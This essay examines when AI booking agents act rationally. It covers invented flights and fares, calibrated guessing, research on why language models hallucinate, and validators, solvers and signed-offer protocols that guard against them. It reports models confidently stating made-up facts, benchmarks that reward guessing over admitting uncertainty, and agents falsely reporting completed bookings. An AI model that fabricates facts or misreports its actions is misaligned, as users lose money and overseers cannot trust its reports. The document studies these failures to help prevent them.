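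The claim that a rational choice can rest on false beliefs seems right, and agents make it easier to see. A language model can invent a flight with a matching timetable, fare and baggage allowance, and the result may be more coherent than a real search reply with a missing field.

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond drew a related contrast between coherence and correspondence. A judgement has coherence if it is consistent with a person's other judgements and with the rules of logic and probability. It has correspondence if it matches the world. People mostly judge a weather forecaster by correspondence, because they care whether it rains when she says it will, and not much about how she reached her forecast.

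Correspondence also differs from fit with the evidence, since a forecaster who reads her charts perfectly will still be wrong on some days. Over several hundred days, though, good use of evidence tends to produce accurate forecasts. A developer can therefore learn much more about how well an agent handles evidence from its accuracy over thousands of bookings than from a single booking that went wrong.

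Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality also relaxes the standard. Simon argued that people, because of their limits, choose the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. A satisficing agent with a limit of $310 can stop at the $300 fare. It may falsely believe that $300 is the lowest price when an airline it never searched is selling a seat for $280, but it has still acted sensibly.

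Limits on search can excuse an agent for missing an option, but not for inventing one. Satisficing makes an invented option more damaging. An agent with a $250 limit would pass over fares of $300, $325 and $360 and keep looking, but it would stop at an invented $240 fare.

### Three agents and one missing flight

Suppose three agents each have a user who wants the cheapest direct flight. Each passes over a real $300 fare and tries to book the same nonexistent $240 flight.

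The first agent searched a stale database, and the reply listed the flight at $240. The airline had withdrawn the flight an hour earlier, but the reply did not show this.

The second agent saw the $240 flight on an airline's offers page, then ignored its own search result marking the flight as withdrawn and tried to book it.

The third agent made the flight up. It then correctly compared its $240 fare with the others, confirmed that the flight was direct and on the right day, and chose it because it was cheapest.

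| Standard | Stale database | Ignored search result | Made-up flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The evidence | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Coherence alone | Passes | Passes only if it never took in the search result | Passes if the invented details agree with each other |

Like the man in the bar, the agent with the stale database chose rationally, because it asked a normally reliable source, got a clear answer and acted on it. The choice would not have been rational if the reply had carried a date from six weeks before, because the agent would then have had evidence that the flight might no longer be available.

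Whether the choice was rational may also depend on what counts as evidence. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes the evidence that is available from the evidence available to the person deciding, and for an agent the difference may be a single tool call. A second search just before payment would have shown that the flight was gone. If a careful person would have run that search, the agent isn't excused by not having seen the result.

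The agent that ignored its search result is like the man in the garage. Its $240 fare came from the offers page, so the fare would pass Cao and colleagues' data faithfulness test even though the later search counts against it. The agent is also incoherent if it accepted that the flight was withdrawn and still treated it as bookable, because it then contradicted itself, as Tom did. If the search result had no effect on the agent, its beliefs may be as consistent as Tim's.

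The agent that made up the flight reasoned correctly after that first step, and it breaks none of Savage's axioms. It fails the evidence standard because nothing it received indicated that the flight existed. Even if a model's training counts as evidence, much as a person's memory does, having read about many $240 fares on this route would give the agent some reason to believe that such fares come up, but none to believe that this flight is on sale today.

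The grounding requirement differs here from the standards applied to people. If facts must be accurate, the agent with the stale database fails because of an error that neither coherence nor the evidence standard would count against a person. Only under stricter views, such as the rule that people should act only on what they know, would a person also be at fault. If facts must be traceable, the result matches the evidence standard for that agent and for the one that made up the flight, but the agent that ignored its search result passes when it would fail the evidence standard.

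### Whether to ask more of an agent than of a person

People might still have good reasons to hold agents to a stricter standard than they hold each other. One is that checking takes an agent little effort. A traveller who wants to confirm a fare has to go back to the site or ring the airline, while an agent can repeat its search in seconds.

A language-model agent can also repeat an error far more often than a person can. If a human travel agent makes 2,000 bookings a year and gets one in a thousand wrong, two customers are affected, but a model with the same error rate that makes a million bookings affects a thousand. The human agent's colleagues may also catch the mistake, whereas copies of one model are likely to share it.

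Someone who picks her own flight knows whether she looked it up, but a user who reads "the cheapest direct flight is $240" can't tell which of the three agents wrote it.

One argument against a stricter standard is that the evidence standard already accounts for easy checks. How much checking is reasonable depends on how easy it is and how much is at stake, so an agent that skips a two-second search before a non-refundable payment is already unreasonable by the standard people apply to each other. Requiring true beliefs also wouldn't give the agent anything more to do. Once it has made every sensible check, it can't tell which of its remaining beliefs are false, just as Jill can't tell which option is the cure.

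Checking also has drawbacks. A seat may sell while the agent is confirming it, and a user who only wants ideas for a weekend away would gain little from an agent that refused to mention a typical fare until it had looked one up. Since the user can't see where a fare came from, the agent should show her the source and the time of the search. Unlike a promise of accuracy, this would let her tell a stale fare from an invented one.

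These replies are convincing about individual choices, but they don't answer the point about repeated errors. A developer who finds that one booking in a thousand fails because of a stale database should fix the database, even if every agent that used it decided rationally. Such failures are a reason to demand accuracy from the whole service over many bookings, but they don't make any of the agents irrational.

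Some of the disagreement is about the word "rational". In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish two senses. In the deflationary sense, a machine is rational if it does what it is supposed to do. In the representational sense, it is rational if its behaviour arises in the right way from internal states such as beliefs. A booking agent is supposed to book real flights, so all three agents failed in the deflationary sense, and an axiom that facts must be accurate is a sensible product requirement. The human standards of rationality belong to the representational sense, and they apply to an agent only if it has something like beliefs.

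### Whether language models have beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a language model is more like a toaster or a person with contradictory beliefs. They call things like toasters arational, rather than irrational, because the norms of rationality do not apply to them, whereas the person is subject to those norms and falls short of them.

Hofweber and colleagues think it is too quick to conclude that models have beliefs because they know facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing something involves believing it. People can learn facts from a dictionary, or learn which animals passed by from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Even if a model's internal states do represent the world, they may not be beliefs, because belief differs from other kinds of representation in having truth as its standard of correctness. For example,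 someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake, but would be mistaken to believe it.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model does not meet that condition if it has only been through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. The purpose of its internal states is to help it predict text, and a false but simpler picture of the world would serve that purpose better if it improved the predictions. Later training in which human raters reward truthful answers can give the states a second purpose, which is to help the model answer truthfully, and they may then count as beliefs. The same may be true if developers deliberately choose the training text for its truth, or if the model receives input from the world through a camera. (Hofweber and colleagues call a model with a camera "grounded", but the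 word can also describe a statement that someone can trace to a source.) A flight search might play a similar role to the camera, since it makes what the model writes depend on what an airline is selling.

They admit that these links to truth are imperfect. Raters reward what they believe is true, even when they are mistaken, and a camera shows only how things look. But human perception is also imperfect, and few people conclude from this that humans have no beliefs.

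It is also not obvious why a model's beliefs should be consistent, since it learns from internet text that is full of contradictions, whereas people learn from a world that contains none. Hofweber and colleagues answer that once a model's states aim at truth, contradictions among them defeat that aim, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true.

For Savage's theory to apply, a model also needs degrees of belief. The probabilities inside a language model are about which word comes next, so they propose a way to convert them. Ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?", add up the probabilities of every way it might agree, as(*p*), and of every way it might disagree, ds(*p*), and take

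cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

Suppose someone asks a model whether the $240 flight exists, and the model gives a probability of 54% to "yes" or an equivalent, 6% to "no" or an equivalent, and 40% to replies that avoid the question. Leaving out the evasive replies, its degree of belief that the flight exists is 0.54 / 0.60, or 90%. By the earlier calculation, that is more than enough to make it try for the flight. The method measures only what the model's answers reveal, and Hofweber and colleagues say it will not work on a model that has learned to lie.

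Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, instead look inside the model and propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. Roughly, these are accuracy (it tends to match the truth), coherence (it fits with related representations), uniformity (it works the same way across subjects) and use (it affects what the model does). They argue from experiments that no single criterion is enough. The tracks in the snow show why use matters, because they are accurate but don't affect what the snow does. A representation may also meet the use criterion at one step of a task and fail it at the next, as the list of page actions did in Aghzal and colleagues' scrambling experiment.

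The two proposals could disagree about a pre-trained model. Its representations might meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, yet on Hofweber and colleagues' argument it would have no beliefs, because nothing in its training aimed at truth. Both proposals tie belief to truth in some way, which partly concedes the point to those who hold that a rational choice must rest on true facts. A false belief can be rational, but it is still defective, and a system whose representations were mostly false might not have beliefs at all.

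This dispute matters most for the agent that invented its flight, because that agent can pass the coherence test only if it has beliefs that cohere. If it has no beliefs, only its text can be consistent, in the way a novel can. Judging the three agents against their evidence depends much less on what happens inside the model. Anyone with the search replies and the booking request can see that a careful person would have trusted the stale database, noticed that the flight was withdrawn, and not listed an invented flight.

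## The case for acting on calibrated guesses

On the third view, an agent may act on a guess, such as one about tomorrow's fare, if its confidence is calibrated (matches how often the agent is right) and a mistake would not do too much harm. By this standard, the agent that made up its $240 flight was wrong to treat an unlikely guess as nearly certain.

### What a guess is worth

Suppose an agent's notes from an earlier session contain a $240 fare. The agent hasn't looked it up again, and a search has just confirmed a different seat at $300. As before, the $300 seat will be gone if the agent tries for the $240 fare and fails, and this time the fallback costs $380. Where *p* is the chance that the remembered fare is still available, relying on memory costs an average of

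240*p* + 380(1 − *p*)

At 90% confidence this comes to $254, which is $46 less than the verified seat. The agent breaks even when *p* is 80/140, or about 57%. Above that it should rely on its memory, and below that it should take the $300 seat. In general,

break-even confidence = (cost of failure − verified price) / (cost of failure − remembered price)

The break-even point depends on how much a failed booking would cost. If it would make the user miss a wedding, and she estimates the total cost at $3,000, the break-even point rises to about 98%, so a 90% guess is no longer good enough. If she could fall back on a $310 seat, a 14% chance of success would be enough. An average can also mislead someone who is only booking once. She will pay either $240 or $380, not the average of $254, so if she has exactly $300 to spend, she should take the verified seat.

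The agent can also check the fare first. If the fare is still there, it pays $240. If not, it pays $300 for the other seat, which is still available. At 90% confidence, the average is $246, which is $8 less than booking from memory, so checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than $8.

| Chance the $240 fare is real | Book from memory | Take the verified seat | Check first | Most a check is worth |
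|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $254 | $300 | $246 | $8 |
| 57% | $300 | $300 | $266 | $34 |
| 50% | $310 | $300 | $270 | $30 |
| 20% | $352 | $300 | $288 | $12 |

A flight search takes seconds and costs far less than $8, so on this view the agent should usually search. Even at 99% confidence, a check is worth 80 cents. The exceptions are facts that nobody can check, such as tomorrow's fare, and checks that might lose the bargain. At 90% confidence, the agent should skip the check if the $240 seat has more than about a 15% chance of selling during the search.

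### When the confidence is wrong

If remembered fares are really available only half the time, relying on memory costs $310 on average, and the agent loses $10 when it expected to save $46. Its overconfidence also makes it undervalue checking. It thinks a check is worth $8, but checking would lower its average cost from $310 to $270, a saving of $40.

This can happen even if 90% of what the agent remembers is right. Suppose it remembers 100 fares, and the 10 wrong ones are all too low. It acts on a remembered fare only when that fare beats the verified price. All 10 wrong fares beat it, but perhaps only 10 of the right ones do. The agent then acts on 20 fares, half of which don't exist. So its confidence has to be calibrated for apparent bargains in particular, which is harder than being calibrated for fares in general.

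### Why models produce plausible errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace misplaced confidence to two stages of training. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A reader would need to see more than one reply to realise that the model was guessing.

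In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns only to imitate text. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces errors even if every statement in the text is true. They show this by comparing writing a valid statement with the easier task of recognising one.

Divide all the plausible statements a model might produce into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Then set a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training text and half are errors picked at random from *E*. The task is to say which are valid. Any pretrained model can take this test, because it assigns every statement a probability. Count its answer as "valid" when that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors in the set. Kalai and colleagues prove that

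err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The symbols mean the following:

- err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong.
- err_iiv is the share of test items the model misclassifies ("iiv" is short for "is it valid").
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and the share of the training text they make up.

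If |*V*|/|*E*| is 1%, δ is 2%, and a model misclassifies 10% of the test items, then at least 17% of what it writes is wrong.

The proof considers the two ways a model can fail the test, which are accepting errors and rejecting valid statements. Each error the model accepts has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so if it accepts a tenth of all the errors, they must make up at least a tenth of its output. If it rejects a tenth of the training text, then a tenth of its own output, give or take δ, must be statements it would also reject. Each valid statement it rejects has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of its output, and the rest of the rejected statements are errors. Errors and valid statements each make up half the test, so the two failure rates add up to twice err_iiv.

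For many facts the two subtracted terms are small. One is small because wrong answers far outnumber right ones. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and a fare has hundreds of wrong dollar amounts for each right one. The other, δ, is small because pretraining tends to scale those probabilities up or down whenever that would make the model fit its text better.

How often a model fails the test depends on the subject. Models rarely make spelling errors, because spelling follows patterns they can learn. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound, based on the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom miss Einstein's birthday because it appears so often. The bound draws on an idea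 from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of observations seen only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in a text appear only once, there must be many others that don't appear at all.

The exact bound subtracts a term for the number of wrong answers, a correction of (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for the number of training examples *N*, and δ. The correction for *N* is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion.

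Fares partly follow patterns, such as higher prices at Christmas, so the second bound doesn't apply to them exactly. Unlike birthdays, though, fares can change after training ends, sometimes within hours, which makes them harder for a model to get right.

A small δ, which is a kind of calibration, guarantees errors, but this is compatible with the case for acting on calibrated guesses because δ concerns the probabilities inside the model, not how it words its answers. A pretrained model might give each of twenty fares a 5% chance, which could be exactly right, and then state one of them as fact. A program that acted on that statement would book the flight, while one that acted on the 5% probability would not.

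The bounds also don't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached, programmed to reply "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would imitate ordinary text poorly.

### Why later training keeps the guesses

The second stage, post-training, turns a model that imitates text into an assistant, and developers could use it to teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining, such as by saying "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this rule.

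Two hypothetical models can each answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. On the other 40, the first abstains, while the second guesses and is right one time in five. The second model scores 68 and the first 60, but the second also gives 32 false answers. A developer who chose a booking agent by score alone would choose the worse one.

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

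*t* / (1 − *t*)

points. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives 2 for this case, but the formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, since it will earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 70% it would lose 0.2 points and should abstain. Under this rule the cautious model still scores 60, and the guesser falls to −28.

The flight example is a question of this sort. A right guess saves the user $60 compared with the verified seat, and a wrong one costs her $80, or 4/3 as much. Setting *t*/(1 − *t*) equal to 4/3 gives a threshold of 4/7, the same 57% as before. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a benchmark can set penalties to match real harms, because the harms differ between tasks and users, so they accept thresholds that may be arbitrary, provided the model is given them. A booking agent, however, can often calculate the threshold from the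 prices available to it.

Giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the grader gives no credit for "I don't know", guessing still scores better on average whenever the search returns no clear answer. That fits the earlier finding that Gemini 2.5 Flash often invented values when a tool reported success but had redacted the value.

### Teaching models to abstain

Since then, several groups have tried to make models abstain at the right times, with mixed results. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, while the reward for "I don't know" varied between runs. When that reward is 0.3, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 65% sure.

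With that reward, wrong answers from Qwen-3-4B fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and right answers fell from 67.5% to 48.0%. The model gave up about 20 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 22 wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the net benefit barely moves, from 35 points per 100 questions to about 38. If it does three times as much harm, the model goes from −30 to 17. (The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.)

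Under the same reward, the smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, learned to abstain on every question. It had been right less than half the time, so always abstaining earned more than answering everything, and training never got it to answer only the questions it could answer correctly. On open-ended maths problems, it kept answering everything because it almost never said "I don't know" at first, so training had almost no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues addressed this by first training it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". Wrong answers then fell from 50% to 26%, and right ones from 50% to 35%.

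A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a second program decide which answers to release to the user. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. They used a rescaled version of the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, with thresholds of 65% and 85%. Their simpler filter prompted the model to judge whether its own answer was true, converted the reply into a probability using 500 practice questions, and released the answer only if the probability was above the threshold. Their learned selector was a separate copy of the model trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong.

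The results below are per 100 questions, averaged over the two thresholds. TriviaQA and NQ-Open are sets of short factual questions. The filter and selector were trained only on TriviaQA.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: model told the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| TriviaQA: confidence filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| TriviaQA: learned selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |
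| NQ-Open: model told the threshold | 14.8 | 42.3 | 42.9 |
| NQ-Open: learned selector | 5.4 | 4.1 | 90.5 |

On TriviaQA, the selector removed about 30 wrong answers but also 19 right ones. It was clearly better than the filter, which blocked 11 more right answers and few additional wrong ones. At the 85% threshold, the filter released only two of 2,000 answers. Training the model itself to abstain gave inconclusive results, with gains that varied between training runs.

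The NQ-Open result is the worrying one for booking agents. The questions were of the same general kind, but 43% of the answers that the selector released were marked wrong, and a program that never answered would have scored higher under these penalties. Some of this was due to errors in automatic marking, since a human review of 150 responses found 40 that had been wrongly failed. Correcting them narrowed the gap but did not show that the selector was better than never answering. If confidence that works for one set of trivia questions fails on another, it may not work for air fares either.

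Some evidence suggests that models have better information about which questions they can't answer than their replies show. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before each model began its reply, the researchers compared its strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to abstain. The difference was a fairly good guide to which questions had answers, yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Gemma 4B had the highest rate, at 41%.

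Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those in the model. Those that push towards an answer act in the early layers, while those that push towards abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small program that read these components directly was right about when to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own tendency to answer or abstain, and it made fewer than half as many needless refusals. So some unfounded answers come from a failure to use information the model already has. Developers can build on this finding, though an unanswerable question is easier to detect than an outdated fare.

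### How the leading models score

These experiments used small models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used test for leading models, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer.

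When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. The improvement is larger than the difference in scores, because this version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

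The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of questions a model answered wrongly as a share of those it answered wrongly, partially or not at all. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%. The lowest on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 17%.

The net score and the hallucination rate reward different things. Claude Fable 5.2's scores imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9% without a full answer, so when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not. The net score deducts only one point for an error, which makes guessing worthwhile at anything above 50% confidence. If the penalty were nine points, guessing would be worthwhile only above 90% confidence, and the same answers would score −29, although a model told about the penalty might well answer fewer questions.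 A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by refusing most questions. A tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, ranks third on that measure, at 8%.

For an agent that has to act on what it remembers, the useful comparison is at the confidence threshold its task requires. A net score approximates this comparison for the flight, which has a 57% break-even point, but the hallucination rate is more informative for the wedding.

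### What developers ask of their models

Developers also set out in writing how their models should handle uncertainty, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, built around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An agent falls short of this if it presents a remembered fare as current without saying it is uncertain, or reports a payment it never made.

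This duty to disclose allows an agent to guess as long as it admits to guessing, but it doesn't settle how sure an agent must be before it pays for something. Another part of the Spec sets a limit that the expected-cost calculation lacks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an instruction that the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. The passage is about second thoughts, such as regret over an angry email, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that is 90% sure its user would accept a flight one day later. Even if that guess is well calibrated, she hasn't agreed to the change, so the agent should ask her.

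Mowshowitz says the Spec sets out principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models stresses character and virtue. Both documents state aims that models may not fully meet. In OpenAI's own tests, the later GPT-5 models' rates of compliance with the Spec were in the mid-to-high 80s per cent.

### Confidence that users cannot see

One objection is that a user can't see how confident an agent is. Asking the agent for a percentage may not help, because the percentage is more generated text and could be as unfounded as the fare. Nobody could then enforce a rule that lets agents act on well-calibrated guesses.

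Kalai and colleagues have a good reply, which is to test the model's behaviour and ignore its statements about itself. A model has what they call behavioural calibration if, at any stated threshold, it answers when its probability of being right is above that threshold and otherwise abstains. A developer can run an agent through bookings with known outcomes at thresholds such as 50%, 75% and 90%, and count how often the fares it acts on are real. If it acts on 400 fares at the 90% threshold, the count will show its true success rate to within about three percentage points. Far fewer fares would be enough to reveal an agent that is right only half the time.

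But the audit has to use cases like the ones the agent will act on. Given the NQ-Open result, a developer would be unwise to test an agent on trivia and then deploy it on fares, or to test it on all fares when it acts only on those that look cheap. Airlines also change how they set prices, so an audit from the spring may be out of date by the autumn.

An audit helps the developer more than the user, who makes one booking and can't run 400. If the agent marks the fare as a guess, she can weigh the risk against things the agent may not know about, such as the wedding.

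## The case for making the surrounding software guarantee the facts

The fourth view applies the grounding requirement to the whole system rather than to the model alone. The model may propose the $240 flight any number of times, as long as a validator stops the agent from booking it. A validator is a program outside the model that accepts or rejects the model's proposals.

Checking facts in the surrounding software avoids the problem of judging a model's confidence. A validator that looks up a flight in the airline's own system returns the same answer whether the model is 54% or 99% sure, and a developer can test it like any other program.

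### Models that propose and programs that check

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for this view in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argue that language models can neither plan reliably nor check their own plans, but are very good at suggesting candidate plans. In their tests, an average of only about 12% of GPT-4's plans would run without errors and reach the goal.

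GPT-4 did worse at graph colouring, a puzzle in which no two connected points may share a colour, when it checked its own answers. It was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. It failed to recognise correct colourings, moved on to other attempts, and sometimes ended with a wrong one.

In the LLM-Modulo design, the model writes a candidate plan and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether the timings work and the total stays within budget. Soft critics judge style and preference. A language model can serve as a soft critic, but Kambhampati and colleagues don't trust one as a hard critic if the system is to offer guarantees. A controller adds the critics' objections to the next prompt, and the loop repeats until every hard critic accepts the plan.

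People take part at only two points. Experts help build the domain description that the critics rely on, and the user fills in whatever her request left out. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop partly because someone who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be supplying the answer without noticing.

One hard critic could check whether the search returned the flight, and another whether it is direct. A soft critic could assess whether the user would put up with a 5 a.m. departure. The $240 flight fails the first check, so the model has to try again.

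GPT-4 alone solves about a third of the problems in Blocksworld, a standard set of block-stacking problems, on the first attempt. With an external checker and up to 15 rounds, success rose to 82% on Blocksworld and to 70% on a set of delivery problems. If every retry had the same independent chance of success, 15 rounds would solve more than 99% of the Blocksworld problems, so a model evidently fails on some problems however often the checker rejects its answer.

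On a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for the blocks and actions, the system solved only about 10% of the problems, but every plan it returned had passed the validator. Because of the validator, the system returned no plan where it would otherwise have returned a wrong one. The training experiments on abstention had the same goal, but the validator achieved it without changing the model.

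These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current ones plan. But even a perfect planner would need a validator, because only the airline's current data can show whether a $300 seat is still available.

### Choosing from a list

The simplest safeguard is to make the model choose by identifier. Suppose a flight search returns three results, labeled K7 ($300), M2 ($325) and Q9 ($360). The model must answer with one of those labels, and the software rejects anything else. If the model invents a $240 flight, it can't select it, because that flight has no label. The labels should be arbitrary codes rather than flight numbers, because a flight number the model makes up may match a real flight.

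The software then copies the price from the search result into the message the user sees, so she sees $300 even if the model has written in its notes that K7 costs $240.

The model can still make a bad choice with this safeguard in place. If it hallucinates a fare of $240 for M2, it will pick M2, and the software will accept the booking at the actual price of $325. The user then pays $25 more than she needed to because of a made-up fare that never appeared on her screen. A developer can prevent this by having ordinary code sort the results by price.

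### Checking again before paying

Choosing from a list also doesn't protect against stale results, such as a $300 fare for K7 that has since risen to $340. The software should therefore check K7 with the airline again just before paying, and go ahead only if the flight still exists and costs no more than the fare the agent showed the user. Here it would stop, run the comparison again and find M2 at $325.

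The fare can still change between the check and the payment. To close this gap, the booking request can include the condition that K7 be booked only if the total is at most $300. The airline's system then checks the price and books the seat in one step, so the fare can't change in between.

This would have caught the $209 upgrade that Mistral-Large-3 had quoted at $69. The booking system would have refused a request with a $69 limit, and the agent would have had to go back to the customer with the true price.

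### Handing the choice to a solver

A developer can also take the choice away from the model and give it to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of conditions or proves that none exist. If *R* is the set of flights the search returned and *d* is the day the user wants to travel, the problem is to

choose *i* in *R* with the lowest price(*i*), where direct(*i*) is true and date(*i*) = *d*

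The $240 flight isn't in *R*, so no solution can include it.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, built a travel planner on this principle. A model first turns the request into a list of steps in plain English, such as "the first journey is on day 0 and the last on day 2", and then uses worked examples to turn each step into code. The code calls the flight, hotel and restaurant searches and passes the conditions to the Z3 solver. It can therefore pass facts from the search to the solver without the model rewriting them, which removes a common source of invented fares.

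The pass rates below are for TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day trips within the United States, and count only plans that meet every constraint.

| Method | Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | GPT-4 | 0.6% |
| Model alone, with all the information supplied | o1-preview | 10% |
| LLM-Modulo | GPT-4-Turbo | 20% |
| LLM-Modulo | o1-preview | 65% |
| Model writes code for a solver | Best of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral-Large | 93.9% |

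The solver system did best even though it used older models than o1-preview. Given enough time, Z3 finds a plan whenever one exists, so the remaining failures probably come from the 30-minute limit that Hao and colleagues set or from models mistranslating the request.

The solver is also useful when a request is impossible, which is when a model working alone may be most likely to make something up. In one example, a user wanted to fly from St. Petersburg to Rockford, but no such flight existed. Z3 identified the flight as the condition it couldn't meet. The model then searched for places with flights from St. Petersburg and suggested one of them instead. Hao and colleagues tested this on two sets of impossible requests, with simulated users who responded to the suggestions in different ways. On average, the system turned 81.6% of one set and 91.7% of the other into trips it could plan.

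Kambhampati and colleagues object to designs that use a model only as a translator, because a solver can handle only problems that someone can state in its language. They concede that a solver can use orders of magnitude less computation where it does apply. A solver can clearly find the cheapest direct flight, but a request for "somewhere quiet for a weekend" needs a model to suggest places, and critics to rule some out.

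More recent work gives the planner control of several agents. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, by Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, describes a system in which a symbolic planner sets out a trip in broad steps, such as a flight, then a taxi, then a hotel. A booking agent based on the model Gemma4-31B carries out each step and chooses the specific flight or room. After every booking, a monitor compares the result with the plan. If the booking failed, the system retries it. If the booking succeeded but conflicts with the rest of the trip, the system updates its description of the situation and makes a new plan.

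That second kind of failure is more serious, because no database would reject the booking. The flight exists and the fare is correct, but the plane lands after the last taxi has gone. The system also relies on agents to report what they have done, and Daneshi and colleagues warn that those reports can be wrong. If an agent falsely reports that it has completed a booking, the planner will plan the rest of the trip around that booking.

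### Offers that the seller signs

All these designs require trusting the agent's developer to run the checks, whereas anyone can check a signed offer. The airline lists the flight, date, price, refund terms and expiry time, and adds a digital signature that only it can produce. If the model changes the price from $300 to $240, the signature no longer matches. The model also can't produce a valid signature for a flight it made up. If the airline promises to honour its signed offers, the user still gets the signed price when the fare rises before the offer expires.

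Payment protocols for agents build on similar ideas. In the version of the Agent Payments Protocol that Google published in September 2025, the seller signs the cart first, and a user who is present then approves it with her own signature, typically using a key stored on her phone. This ties her approval to particular items at a particular price. If she won't be present, she can sign instructions in advance, such as to book a direct flight on 12 May for no more than $310. The agent still has to choose within those instructions, so they limit what a bad decision can cost but don't ensure a good one.

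The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published the same month, keeps the cart on the seller's server. The agent can ask to add or change an item, but the server replies with the actual contents and total. To pay, the agent passes on a token that works only for that seller, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time. A token capped at the $240 the user approved won't cover a $300 total.

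Both protocols bind the purchase to what the seller is offering, but neither can establish that the agent compared the right offers beforehand. An agent that overlooked the $300 flight can still present a properly signed cart for the $360 one.

### When the seller shuts agents out

All of these checks need the seller's cooperation, which an airline can withhold. On 11 November, United Airlines announced in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) that it would block unauthorised personal AI agents on its website and app, and through travel agencies and fare aggregators.

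United gave several reasons. Customers who share their login details with an agent may expose sensitive information. The agent may make purchases they didn't intend, change their accounts or spend their air miles. The agent could also break federal rules, for example at check-in, where a human has to confirm that the bags contain no explosives or other banned items. United's statement doesn't mention invented flights or fares, although an invented fare could lead to an unintended purchase.

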